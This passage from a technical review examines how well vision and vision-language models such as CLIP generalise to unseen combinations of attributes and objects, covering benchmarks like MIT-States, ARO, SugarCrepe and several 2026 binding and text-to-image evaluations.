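This kind of training can fail when the features are additive but the concept directions are not orthogonal. Let the red cube be at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0), the red pill at (−1.5, 2) and the blue pill at (0.5, 2). These features are exactly additive, and a linear probe can separate the colours because $x + 0.75y$ is 0 for both red objects and 2 for both blue ones. But the widest-margin probe trained without the blue pill has its boundary at $x = 1$ and misclassifies the blue pill as red. The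 2025 theorem avoids this failure because its classifier is built by solving for the concept vectors. The 2026 paper proves that, in the same two-value setting, ordinary training also succeeds when the features are both additive and orthogonal.

### How close pretrained models come

The group measured both properties in DINO and in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that match images with captions. They used dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, which has rendered animals against different backgrounds. They kept only the feature directions that trained probes used, and rescaled them so that a few dominant ones could not inflate the score. Sums of concept vectors then had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

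The directions for different factors were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Training evidently moves the features towards the predicted structure, but sums explain only about half of the variation in these directions (R² of about 0.5).

On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. The group trained the probes on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. If that tenth was chosen at random, this is a fairly easy test for a dataset with six factors, like dSprites, because nearly every pair of values still occurs in training. The correlation also held when training covered as little as 0.1% of the combinations.

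This does not establish that additive features cause the better accuracy. A larger model or more varied pretraining data could improve both. The two measures are also linked by construction, like those of Schott and colleagues, because the R² includes the features of the unseen combinations. Changing only the additivity of a model's features would give stronger evidence. Bradley did something similar by rebuilding a diffusion model to make its scores local.

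The necessity theorem does not close this gap, because it assumes success from every permitted training set. Success from one set requires much less. In the earlier example, the readable but non-additive features fail when the blue pill is missing from training. If the blue cube is missing instead, the widest-margin probe puts the colour boundary at 0.4 and classifies all four combinations correctly.

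Pretrained models are closer to this situation, since developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readout is retrained, but in practice the choice of training images also shapes the encoder. The paper describes exact stability as an idealisation and suggests a version that allows small differences between readouts. Most factors in the measured datasets have more than two values, which the proof does not cover.

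## Tests of large pretrained models on rare and unseen combinations

In a controlled experiment, the researchers know every training picture, but nobody can check every picture in a web-scale training set. This creates a contamination problem, because the tested combination may have appeared in the training data. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it may recognise a purple cauliflower because some of those images showed one.

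Researchers have tried several ways round this problem, and "unseen" means something different in each.

| Approach | A combination counts as unseen if | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold pairs from labelled photographs | no photograph in the benchmark's training set has that label | the network may have met it in pretraining |
| Render artificial scenes | the researchers left it out of any further training | the same |
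| Train CLIP from scratch on chosen images | the chosen images do not include it | the models are much smaller than those in use |
| Search the pretraining data | no training example contains all its objects | the search misses objects that captions omit |

### Photographs labelled with an attribute and an object

Some benchmarks label each photograph with a pair such as "wet dog" and withhold certain pairs from training. MIT-States, which Trager and colleagues also used, has 28,175 possible pairs, but its standard split has only 1,262 in training and another 400 in the test. In *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier methods chose only from these 1,662 pairs, so "ripe dog" was never a possible answer. They made the same methods choose from every possible pair, on MIT-States and on the shoe photographs of UT Zappos, which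 has only 192 possible pairs.

The table gives accuracy on photographs of unseen pairs, after the researchers adjusted how strongly each method favours such pairs.

| Method | MIT-States, listed pairs | MIT-States, all pairs | UT Zappos, listed pairs | UT Zappos, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMN | 20.1% | 0.9% | 60.0% | 18.1% |
| LabelEmbed+ | 20.1% | 2.5% | 61.9% | 36.5% |
| SymNet | 25.2% | 7.0% | 57.4% | 44.6% |
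| CompCos | 24.6% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 46.8% |

CompCos is the group's own method. It converts the image and every pair of words into vectors and picks the closest pair, but it also estimates which pairs are plausible. For attribute $s$ and object $o$, it calculates

$$\rho(s,o) = \max_{o' \in O_s} \cos\big(\varphi(o), \varphi(o')\big)$$

where $O_s$ is the set of objects that had attribute $s$ in training and $\varphi$ gives an object's vector. If the training set shows wet dogs but no wet cats, "wet cat" still gets a high score because the vectors for cats and dogs are similar. CompCos averages this with a matching score that compares attributes, and rules out the least plausible pairs.

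The drop on MIT-States comes largely from the longer list of possible answers. SymNet's object accuracy fell only from 28.3% to 26.3%, though its attribute accuracy fell from 26.3% to 17.0%. Specialised methods remained competitive for some years. Jayasekara, Pham and colleagues report in *Unified Framework for Open-World Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2024) that their method beat large vision-language models on two datasets when all pairs were allowed.

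Bad labels also keep the scores on MIT-States low. The labels come from an early image search engine, which relied on the text around each picture. Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020), in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, showed people the photographs and asked them to pick the best and second-best attribute from a list. Only 32% picked the dataset's attribute first, and 47% picked it first or second. The researchers concluded that about 70% of the labels are noise, and *WARM-CAT* (2026) repeats this figure.

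The true share of wrong labels is probably lower, because several attributes can fit the same photograph. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (Naeem, Xian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cat labelled only for its surface texture, although the dataset also has words for its size and age. A rater who chose the age would have disagreed with a correct label. A model that gave the same answer would be marked wrong, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. Models do better on a cleaned version of the dataset that accompanies *WARM-CAT*, despite having fewer training images. Part of the improvement may come from the smaller number of unseen pairs in its test, which has 186 instead of 400.

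Unseen combinations remain difficult even when the labels are clean. Atzmon and colleagues also rendered 7,500 images for each of 24 pairs of colour and shape, all correctly labelled. When trained on half of the pairs, a standard method that matches images to label vectors scored 86% on familiar pairs but 26% on unseen ones. The group's own method, which learns separate representations of colour and shape and penalises statistical dependence between them, scored 84% on familiar pairs and 47% on unseen ones.

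### Training CLIP on chosen styles

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, avoided most of the contamination problem by training their own CLIP models on data they had selected. Their two factors were object class and picture style. For example, a model might learn from photographs of cats and dogs, plus sketches of cats, and then have to recognise sketches of dogs. The base data was almost entirely photographs, and they added clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches in various mixtures.

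| Training data | Accuracy on the withheld sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, sketches of other test classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, sketches of classes outside the test | 27.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, sketches of other test classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
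| Photographs, four other styles, sketches of the withheld classes too | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped a great deal, but adding sketches of other test classes did not help. The second result is surprising because those sketches link the sketch style to classes that also appear in photographs, so the training pairs satisfy Dong and Ma's connection condition. A model with exactly additive outputs would therefore have generalised.

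Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning a shortcut. If the training set contains sketches of cats but not of dogs, a model can learn that a sketch always shows one of the sketched classes, which is wrong for every withheld sketch. They therefore replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with photographs alone and nine with the other styles included, which supports their explanation. However, the replacements came from a different collection, so their variety may also have contributed.

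The pattern was similar with other base datasets and image encoders. The models failed on quick drawings, however, even after training on every other style. The group attribute this to such drawings lacking features in common with other pictures. The model trained on the best mixture without the withheld sketches still scored seven points below the model that had seen them.

### Searching the pretraining data

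When the pretraining data are public, researchers can find test examples that a model cannot have seen, without changing the model. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* for CLIP models trained on five kinds of dataset, the largest with 400 million examples. They started with 945 nouns from two standard collections of captioned photographs. They counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They then kept the test examples whose objects each appeared in the pretraining data but never all in the same example.

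Between 17% and 44% of the test captions met this condition, depending on the pretraining set. The models had to find the photograph that matched each caption, and a search succeeded if the right photograph was among the top ten results. They did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones.

Success depended on how often each object had appeared by itself. Wiedemer and colleagues summarise this for a test example with $n$ objects by the geometric mean of their frequencies:

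$$f_{\text{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

If one object occurs 10,000 times in pretraining and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000 and the ordinary average is 5,050, so a rare object lowers the geometric mean sharply. The researchers chose the geometric mean because they assumed that a model must recognise each object independently, so that the chances of success multiply. The success rate rose consistently with this measure across model designs and sizes. The researchers conclude that rare objects limit recombination and that a more balanced training set would help.

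This is the most direct evidence that a model trained on web data can recombine objects, but the test is fairly easy. A caption that names a dog, a ball, a bench and a tree counts as new if no training example contains all four, even if many contain three. The search also misses objects that the captions don't mention, so some of the "new" combinations probably did appear in training images. When the task was instead to find captions for images, 89–98% of the test examples counted as new, mainly because captions often leave out background objects.

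Finding a photograph of a dog and a bench also requires only recognising the two objects. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to scenes where a model must assign attributes to several objects.

### Recombination without binding

A model that has often seen cubes and spheres in both red and blue does not need to recombine colours and shapes to describe a red cube beside a blue sphere. It does need to bind each colour to the right object to distinguish this scene from one with the colours swapped. A blue pill on its own may be a new combination, but it does not require the same binding because there is only one object the colour can belong to.

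*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested both abilities with rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. It used 14 of the 24 colour-shape pairs for training, two for validation and eight for testing. For each image, a model had to choose the correct caption from five. The table compares CLIP as released, CLIP fine-tuned on these images, and a simple model that represents a caption as the sum of one vector per word.

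| Model | One object | Two objects | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 92.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP after further training | 78.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of word vectors | 85.2% | 21.4% | 25.5% |

In the two-object test, the options for a red cube beside a yellow sphere would include "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random captions. A model that detects only which colours and shapes are present can usually rule out the random captions and guess among the other three, scoring about 33%. The released CLIP scored close to this, and only 1.5% of its errors had both the colour and the shape wrong.

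Further training raised CLIP's two-object score to 86.9% on the training pairs but reduced it to almost zero on the withheld ones. The choice of withheld pairs helps to explain the drop. Red cubes were withheld, but red spheres and yellow cubes were not, so both swapped captions in the example were labels the model had seen in training. The model favoured these familiar pairs, much as the autoencoders drew a sphere when they should have drawn a pill.

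The score of zero for spatial relations is limited evidence because the test contained only one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube. A model could score zero by consistently choosing the same wrong description. The released CLIP scored 26.8% on the 20 arrangements in the training set.

Lewis and colleagues withheld their test pairs only from the further training. CLIP had very probably seen red cubes before that, so its 92.4% on single objects is weak evidence of recombination. Its failure with two objects is more convincing, since earlier exposure to such scenes should only have helped.

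CLIP retains the information about which colour belongs to which shape. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports that probes can recover whole objects from the image vectors and from the caption vectors separately. A scene's vector is roughly the sum of one vector per object, so the vector for a red cube and a blue sphere differs from the vector for a blue cube and a red sphere. The failure to match colours with shapes appears when CLIP compares an image with a caption, as the title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also indicates.

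### Word order and text shortcuts

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested binding on photographs. Its benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 cases. In most of them, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing would score 50%. When the swap involved attributes, CLIP scored 62% and a newer model, BLIP, scored 88%. When it involved the two objects in a relation, most models scored near or below chance. BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

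The researchers then shuffled the words of every caption in two standard image-search tests. Most models found the right photographs almost as often as before. CLIP is trained on a similar task, picking the right caption for each image from a batch. The wrong captions in a batch rarely contain the same words in another order, so the model can usually pick the right one without learning word order.

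To train CLIP to use word order, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it further with word-swapped captions as wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, compared with 63% for CLIP, and 71% on attributes, compared with 62%. When choosing the correct caption from five orderings of its words, where guessing scores 20%, NegCLIP scored 86% and CLIP 46%.

Much of this improvement did not reflect better understanding of images. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from ARO and similar benchmarks to two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of them matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models, because many wrong captions were ungrammatical or absurd, such as one in which grass eats a horse.

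For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write sensible but wrong captions, and checked by hand that each was false for its image. They then scored both captions in every pair with the two text-only models. For each pair they kept in which the correct caption scored higher, they kept another in which the wrong caption scored higher by about the same amount. This reduced the text-only models' accuracy to about 50%.

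The next table shows how a CLIP model did on swapped captions of the older kind and on those in SugarCrepe.

| Training | Older kind | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| Further training on ordinary captions | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Further training with swapped captions as wrong answers | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| Humans | 100% | 99.5% |

Training on swapped captions added 26 percentage points more than ordinary further training on the older kind of test, but only five on SugarCrepe. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from learning to spot odd sentences. The best scores among the 17 released models were 67% on swapped objects, 75% on swapped attributes, and 97% when the wrong caption named an object not in the picture.

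*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) offers a geometric reason why swaps are so hard for models that, like CLIP, encode the image and the caption separately. If $i$ is the image vector, with length 1, and $t_+$ and $t_-$ are the vectors of the right and wrong captions, the difference between their scores satisfies

$$i \cdot t_+ - i \cdot t_- = i \cdot (t_+ - t_-) \le \|t_+ - t_-\|$$

Captions with the same words tend to have similar vectors, so their scores can differ only slightly, and small errors in the image vector can change which caption scores higher. Across 14 models and 66,598 decisions on SugarCrepe, 73% of the errors occurred on pairs of captions that were closer together than the median. Even a tiny difference in scores can favour the correct caption, so this limit does not make errors inevitable. A probe trained on the caption vectors could also amplify the small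 differences between them, which may be why probes can recover information that CLIP's own comparison does not use.

### Results from 2026

The scores from 2021 to 2023 come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Many current systems are multimodal language models, which process the image and the question together instead of encoding each as a separate vector and comparing the two. Newer tests show how well some of these systems bind properties to objects, but they provide little evidence about recombination because they do not check whether a combination occurred in the training data. They also leave out the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

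Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 photographs for *InstaBind-Lite*, each showing a row of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars in different colours. They asked 9,580 questions, including what colour the leftmost car is and where the red one is. They recorded the colour and position of every object, so they could tell whether a wrong answer described another object in the row.

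| Model | Correct | Answer belongs to another object | Answer fits no object in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |

The two commercial models at the bottom of the table make binding errors far less often than LLaVA-1.5, but they still make some. In every model, 77% to 85% of these errors took the answer from a neighbouring object, which Xu and colleagues see as a sign of competition between neighbours. The effect is real but smaller than the figures suggest, because most rows have only three objects. A model that picked a wrong object at random would choose a neighbour about 60% of the time, if the questions covered every object equally.

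Crowded scenes remain hard for these models. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures accuracy on objects and relations separately and together. As scene complexity rose from level 3 to level 6, joint accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.1% for OpenCLIP and from 33.1% to 16.9% for a Qwen3 model. Both did better when the parts were tested separately, but one CLIP variant, CE-CLIP, did better on the joint test. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls attribute binding a persistent bottleneck and notes that evidence for a colour and for its object often comes from the same part of the image. This is similar to the problem of interactive factors, which the early autoencoders failed to handle.

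Models can also still answer some test questions from the text alone. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, built a set of three-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to several open models, once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image. On 500 questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man wears the pants or the pants wear the man, six models scored 67–95% with the photograph and 66–95% with the grey image. With one wording of the prompt, every model did better with the grey image.

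Other kinds of question depended more on the image, and the models did worse on them. Three recent models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 40–51% on spatial relations and 39–45% on counting, where guessing would give 33%. Nobody checked these automatically generated questions by hand, so some of the errors may come from faulty questions.

Chodavarapu also trained three models further on such questions, with near-miss answers as the wrong options, and tested them on a separate benchmark of spatial relations. LLaVA-NeXT rose from 62.8% to 85.9%, while the other two gained 3.2 and 6.0 points. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the gain was at most about three points. As with NegCLIP, training on near-miss answers can help considerably on similar questions, but much less when the format changes.

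GenEval, a standard test for text-to-image systems, consists of 550 prompts in six categories, ranging from a single object to two objects with specified colours. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes it as saturated and notes that its automatic scoring has drifted. *FiRe* (2026) uses a harder extension of GenEval with more objects and conditions per prompt.

Models still have difficulty with long prompts. The table shows colour scores from *SANEval* (2026) by the number of objects in the prompt, with 1 as the best possible score.

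| System | 1 object | 2 objects | 3–5 objects | 6–10 objects | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Shape scores were much lower, averaging 0.35 for Imagen 4.0 Ultra and 0.30 for GPT Image 1. Colour scores fell as prompts got longer, which could be due to binding errors or missing objects. No system in the table scored above 0.67 for colour even with a single object, when it cannot give the colour to the wrong object. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from something other than confusion between objects, such as wrong colours or errors in the automatic scoring.
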